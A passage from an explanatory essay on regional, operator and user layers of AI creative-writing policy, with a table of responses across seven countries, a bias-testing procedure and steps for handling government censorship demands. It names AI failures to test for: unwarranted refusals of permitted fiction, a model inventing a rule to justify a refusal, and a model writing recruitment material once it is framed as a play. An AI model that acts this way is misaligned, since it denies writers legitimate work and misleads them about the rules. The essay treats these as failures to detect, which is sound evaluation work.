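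The researchers sorted risky content into categories and wrote many policies that allowed different combinations. They then scored possible answers to each request. An answer lost the most points for containing something the policy forbade, fewer for failing to address the request, and the fewest for including risky material that the policy allowed. Finally, they trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers.

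To test the model, they scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, made the score negative if the answer broke the policy, and took the average. A model that fully helped within the policy 70 times in 100, refused 20 times and gave fully helpful but forbidden answers 10 times would score (70 − 10) / 100 = 0.6. The trained model followed policies better than the same model did without the training, when it only had the policies in its prompt. This included policies that weren't used in training. Yin and colleagues had found that a system prompt about regional differences hardly helped GPT-4-turbo, so the training probably matters more than the wording.

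The score doesn't detect unwarranted refusals of fiction, because a refusal counts as zero even when the policy clearly allowed the scene. A developer should count those refusals separately. In the proposed scheme, an operator submits the policy and the developer reviews it, so a reader can't just write "allow everything".

A user's gore setting could also select which policy a filter applies. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that judge whether a text breaks a policy supplied with it. But in OpenAI's own test, which applied several policies to each text, the larger model judged a text correctly under all of them less than half the time.

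Researchers also need to know whether people want different things. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended on whose ratings were counted. The dataset links each rating to a survey of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare people within Mexico as well as compare Mexico with Britain. The conversations were mostly in English and with people recruited online, which limits what PRISM can show about readers in Lahore or Anhui.

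A 2025 follow-up by another team, the Community Alignment dataset, compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 models and found that people's preferences varied far more than the models' answers. This is a practical problem for user settings, because a satire control with five levels is useless if all five produce the same mild joke.

### Unchanged defaults and stored preferences

Most people never change their settings. The usability researcher Jared Spool once asked Microsoft Word users to send in their settings files and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and users assumed that Microsoft had a good reason. It was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros. The survey was informal and the software is old, but the example shows how people can mistake an arbitrary default for expert advice.

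Developers still have to choose a good default even when users can change it. The model can help by asking users what they want when the choice matters, such as asking a novelist how explicit a scene should be. One question is a small interruption for someone writing a book, but it would soon annoy someone who wanted a limerick.

Saved settings also reveal a lot about the person who chose them. A profile that allows explicit scenes between men could expose a gay writer to his family or employer. Age checks add identity documents to this sensitive data. In 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos from a contractor. People had supplied many of these photos to appeal decisions about their age.

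A hostile government can use the record as evidence. An Indian prosecutor who must prove a "deliberate and malicious intention" under section 299 could point to a saved setting that reads "religious satire: harsh". In Pakistan, the prosecutor would not need to prove intent. SpaceXSI's terms allow it to use people's prompts and the replies they receive to comply with government requests, and deleting a private chat can take up to 30 days.

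The safest option is for the user to state a preference in the conversation, the model to apply it to that draft, and the app to delete it with the chat. Users then have to repeat themselves, so more of them will end up with the default. A saved setting is worth the small risk for gore in Ohio but not for religious satire in Karachi, where an operator should not offer to save the choice.

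## Combine the layers, test them and answer government demands

A developer can combine one worldwide default, regional limits and user settings above a fixed floor, as long as it decides in advance which of them takes precedence in a conflict.

### An example policy in five layers

1. The floor bars sexualised depictions of minors, sexual depictions of real people without their consent, threats and recruitment material, and working instructions for serious harm. It applies everywhere, and nobody can switch it off.
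2. The default for fiction is to write what an adult asks for, in the tone they want. If the user leaves something important open, such as how explicit a scene should be, the model asks.
3. A local restriction applies only to users in one country. The developer adds one only if a law there clearly covers what the model or the operator does (and not just later publication), or if the request itself puts the user in serious danger. The user always gets a notice.
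4. Operators can make the default stricter for their product, or start it at the uncut end for adults, but they can't loosen the floor or a local restriction.
5. Users adjust whatever is left, preferably in the conversation itself so that the app stores no record of their tastes.

The floor is deliberately short. Its entries protect people outside the story, except for the ban on sexualising invented minors, which comes closest to matching the law in all seven countries. It leaves out offence because a developer that added "deeply offensive content" would be back to following the strictest country's law everywhere.

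Suppose a novelist in Berlin sends request A, the love scene, through an app for literary fiction. Both lovers are invented adults, so the floor doesn't apply, and the default is to write the scene. German law may require an age check for the scene, so the local layer adds one but leaves the text unchanged. The operator allows full explicitness for verified adults. The novelist asks for less detail towards the end, so the model includes less. If she sent the same outline through a school's homework app, the operator's setting would end the scene before any sex, and the model would tell her so.

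### The four requests in the seven countries

The table shows how the policy answers an adult in each country who wants a draft now and hopes to publish it later. The row for China covers an app that a local operator has built on the model. U marks cells where the law is uncertain. H marks cells where obeying the law, on its most likely reading, would mean cutting or withholding a work that the Covenant's three-part test protects.

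| Country | A: love scene | B: comic prophet | C: torture scene | D: neo-Nazi monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Write | Write | Write | Write |
| United Kingdom | Write | Write | Write | Write |
| Germany | Write after an age check (U) | Write | Write | Write |
| Japan | Write, and warn against publishing the scene alone (U) | Write | Write | Write |
| India | Write, and warn about online publication (U) | Write, and warn about police complaints (U) | Write | Write |
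| Pakistan | Write, and warn about publication (U, H) | Decline, and explain the danger (H) | Write | Write, and warn that the law covers drafts (U) |
| China | Leave out explicit detail, with a notice (U, H) | Write, and warn about publication (U, H) | Write, and warn that editors may cut it (U, H) | Write, and warn that staging needs approval (U) |

The model writes the work in 26 of the 28 cells, and in nine of those it adds a warning or an age check. A conviction in an unmarked cell is possible but would be surprising.

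Five cells have an H. In three of them the model still writes the draft, mainly because the legal risk comes from publishing it. That reasoning is weakest in China, where a provider is responsible for illegal content that its model generates, so a Chinese operator might reasonably be more cautious about B and C than the table suggests. In the other two H cells, B in Pakistan and A in China, the policy withholds something, so they need a fuller defence.

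### Request B in Pakistan: comply, refuse or leave

One reason to comply is that Section 295-C covers private drafts and can lead to a death sentence. Another is that a narrow limit on comedy about Muhammad would affect very few of the model's users. The government could also block the whole service, as it once blocked YouTube. The Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* lists Russia, Turkey and China among the countries that already block some AI services completely.

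A developer that refuses to comply can argue that the law fails the three-part test and that Pakistan has little power over a company with no staff there. The novelist is an adult who can decide for herself after a clear warning. Enforcing this law would also invite further demands.

Leaving the market would ensure that the company's records are never used to convict anyone, but Pakistanis with no interest in religious satire would also lose the model. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, NGOs, investors and academics. Its *Implementation Guidelines* provide for a human rights impact assessment before a company enters or leaves a market with weak protection for free expression.

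The example policy declines this one request and gives the danger as its reason. The limit does not apply to Urdu speakers in Bradford, or to criticism of section 295-C or devotional verse. The novelist in Karachi still doesn't get her story, so a critic could fairly say the policy amounts to compliance. The main reason to accept the policy is that the app's logs could become evidence against her, which adds to the danger. If an app could write the story without keeping any record, a warning would probably be enough.

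### Request A in China: comply, refuse or leave

In this version of request A, the lovers are two men and the app belongs to an operator in Shanghai that licenses a foreign developer's model. If the operator complies, its staff avoid prison, unlike the makers of Alien Chat. The novelist loses some explicit passages, knows they are missing and still gets help with the rest of the book.

The case for refusing is that Chinese rules are hard to defend as a neutral protection of morals, because they class explicit descriptions of homosexual acts with "perversions". But a developer shouldn't make that choice for the operator's employees, who would bear most of the risk while the developer's executives in California would bear little.

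Leaving is the best option in China, because the government requires much more than cutting a love scene, including that training data meet political criteria. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* warns that restricting a model's outputs by controlling its inputs is likely to have disproportionate and unintended effects, and that retraining is difficult. Chinese writers also have domestic models, so they would lose less than Pakistanis would if a foreign developer left.

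GNI's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* concedes that principled conduct and joint advocacy may not change government policy in difficult jurisdictions, so a company that stays in the hope of improving the rules may not succeed. A developer that stays anyway should keep the restriction in a prompt or filter that only Chinese users encounter, and leave the shared model unchanged.

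### A test procedure

A developer can check whether its model follows the table by sending it prompts that differ in only one detail:

1. Write a set of separate plots for each request. For request B, one might be about a prophet who loses an argument with his landlord.
2. Make matched versions of each plot, changing only the religious figure, the country or the target.
3. Send every version several times, each time in a new conversation.
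4. Repeat the test in several languages.
5. Repeat it from the places where users actually are.
6. Have people check the labels that software gives the answers.

The Oversight Board ran its audit only in English so that a model's weaker command of some languages wouldn't be mistaken for political caution. That made countries easier to compare but left out most of the world's users. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a study in *Nature* that did vary the language. Asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that people don't generally consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers linked such differences to government-influenced text in the training data but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

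A tester should therefore compare religions within each language first. If the Urdu stories about Jesus are funny and the Urdu stories about Muhammad are not, poor Urdu can't explain the difference. A gap between the Urdu and English stories is harder to interpret.

Location needs the most care. The Board did not vary it, but noted that the gap might widen if a model detected that a request could create legal liability. A proper test of this needs requests that appear to come from Turkey, India or Pakistan. But nobody should ask a tester in Karachi to type request B, since typing it could itself be a crime. Instead, the developer can set a test account's location to Pakistan from an office abroad. Outside researchers usually can't do this, so the developer should give them such accounts.

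The labels should include "softened" as well as "written" and "refused". The Board's labelling method is worth copying. Two reviewers judged each of 390 responses without seeing each other's label or the software's. They agreed almost perfectly (0.964, where 1 is complete agreement), and the whole group settled the few disputes. Fiction will produce more disputes than protest flyers did, because people differ about what counts as funny. Blanking out the prophet's name before the reviewers read the story would reduce the effect of their own beliefs, though they may still recognise him from the plot.

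### How many prompts the test needs

To detect a gap as wide as the one in the Board's audit (14% against 34%), a tester needs enough prompts to rule out luck. The usual standard is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a real gap of that size. The corresponding constants are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of prompts per group is

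n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.34 × 0.66) / (0.34 − 0.14)² ≈ 68

A version of the formula that pools the two rates gives 71, so 70 prompts per group is a reasonable target. Smaller gaps need many more prompts; for example, telling 14% from 24% takes about 240 per group.

These have to be independent prompts. Sending one prompt 70 times shows how the model treats that prompt, and the result may depend on a single word in it. If each of *m* prompts is sent *k* times, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of *r*, the responses are worth about

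m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. The Board's audit had 40 different prompts per group for flyers and limericks (five jurisdictions, four targets and two formats), and each model received each prompt five times. That makes 200 responses per group for each model. If the correlation were 0.8, which is only an assumption, those 200 would be worth about 48.

The audit was probably too small to reliably detect a 20-point gap for a single model. It was large enough to detect the widest gaps, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4's 16% and 59%, which requires only about 16 independent prompts per group. The 40 prompts weren't fully independent, because they came in sets of eight about the same jurisdiction. The Board's overall result is more reliable than its figures for individual models, because it combines ten models and accounts statistically for differences between jurisdictions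 and targets.

A full test of request B is practical. Running each combination of 70 plots, three religious figures, four languages and three locations three times takes 7,560 responses. False alarms are a larger problem. If there are no real gaps and the comparisons are independent, a tester who makes 20 comparisons at 5% significance has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false gap. Anyone who finds a gap should confirm it with new plots before changing the model.

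### What a failure looks like

| Failure | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction leaks abroad | A poet in Brisbane gets the answer meant for Karachi | Training, or a rule that uses language to guess location |
| The model treats religions unequally | The landlord story is funny about Joseph Smith and solemn about Muhammad, for a user in Ohio | Training, or a filter's list of sensitive words |
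| The model invents a reason | It cites a rule against all religious comedy, then writes the next matched story | Explanations that the model composes itself |
| A local limit is too broad | A user in Karachi can't get a devotional poem | The regional prompt or filter |
| The floor gives way | The model writes a usable recruitment leaflet because the user calls it a play | Training and output filters |

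If the model invents a reason for a refusal, that is a failure even if the refusal was correct, because the user can't challenge a rule that doesn't exist. A fixed notice from the filter is safer than the model's own explanation.

The last row matters because a test that counts only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that never refuses. The tester should also include requests the model ought to decline, such as request D with a real synagogue's address added.

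### Six steps for a government demand

Governments will also ask for changes that the policy doesn't include. Imagine that an official telephones a developer and wants its model to stop "insulting religion". Under GNI's guidelines and the Board's recommendations, the developer could proceed like this:

1. Check the legal basis. Ask for the demand in writing, with the law it relies on, the name of the agency, and the name, title and signature of an authorised official. If the law allows spoken demands, keep a record of the call. Then apply the three-part test to the law itself.
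2. Narrow the demand. "Insulting religion" could cover half of European literature, so ask which specific content the law forbids. Offer a notice before a filter, and don't offer to change the model's training.
3. Limit the change to the territory. A regulator in one country has no authority over readers in another.
4. Notify users. Tell them what is missing, why, and on whose authority.
5. Publish the demand and the response, unless the law forbids it.
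6. Review the restriction on a fixed date, and remove it if the law has changed or tests show that it blocks too much.

If a demand fails the first step, the Global Network Initiative expects its members, in appropriate cases, to seek clarification, ask human rights bodies for help or challenge the government in its own courts. It accepts that no company can fight every demand, so a company can choose cases based on their severity, cost, chance of success and whether they are part of a wider trend. Independent assessors examine each member's progress every two years.

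Google and Meta belonged to the GNI working group that contributed to the policy brief, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not listed as members. A developer can follow the steps without joining, but no outside assessor will check its work.

Governments make some demands without citing any law. In the drill music case, the London police asked Meta to review a track under Meta's own rules. A government could also ask an AI developer to "clarify" its policy on hateful content so that it covers jokes about prophets. The Oversight Board had earlier recommended that Meta publish separate counts of requests based on its rules and requests based on national law. AI developers should do the same, because otherwise informal pressure will look like ordinary policy work.

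Voluntary deals can have the same effect. GNI members promise not to enter agreements that require them to limit users' free expression in ways that conflict with GNI's principles. A national partnership that builds a ruling family's political line into a model would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

The developer should agree to other demands quickly. When Malaysia's regulator demanded safeguards against Grok's sexual images of real people, it found that X and xAI relied mainly on user reports of abuse, according to Michigan Public (2026). Reporting does little for someone whose image is already circulating. The images also violated the floor of the example policy, so the developer should have fixed the model before any government asked.

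A government may ask a company to identify users rather than filter outputs. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a GNI discussion of "reverse searches", in which police start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. American investigators used the technique to identify a ChatGPT user in a child safety case, and Abdalla considers that request appropriately scoped. The same technique could produce a list of everyone in Pakistan who had asked for a joke about Muhammad. A company can't hand over records it hasn't kept, so the safest response to that demand is to decide, long before it arrives, to delete such prompts quickly.

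### What developers now disclose

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect output at every stage, from training to the finished product. It also recommends that they publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. Users should get a notice that identifies the jurisdiction and the restriction, even if the government pressure was informal. Operators should get similar information in the model's documentation.

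Meta, Google and X already do parts of this routinely. They publish some information about government requests to remove content, and in 2024 Meta adopted the Board's advice to tell users when a removal followed such a request.

AI developers mostly report a different kind of demand, for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other information and 28 in emergencies between January and June 2026. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two requests for content such as prompts and replies, 20 for other account data and seven to preserve data. Neither gives a figure for demands to change or restrict what a model writes, so readers can't tell whether there were none or the company doesn't count them.

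OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains how the company enforces its rules and how users can appeal, but it sets out no procedure for government requests to suppress an answer. OpenAI has promised to notify individual users when it omits content for legal reasons, but those notices wouldn't show the public how many demands a government had made or how many the company had resisted.

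European law covers part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires providers of intermediary services to publish reports on their content moderation, including action taken on government orders. OpenAI publishes such a report for the EU. The requirement doesn't cover orders from the Turkish or Pakistani government.

Outsiders sometimes find those orders first. News of a Turkish court's order to block Grok's X account came from the Freedom of Expression Association, a Turkish group that monitors online censorship, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Nobody had yet disclosed which court issued the order.

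A developer could publish much more without naming any user. For each demand, it could list the country, the agency, the law or company rule cited, the content at issue, the company's response, the layer it changed and the next review date. Researchers could then run matched prompts before and after the change to check whether a limit meant for one country had affected users elsewhere.
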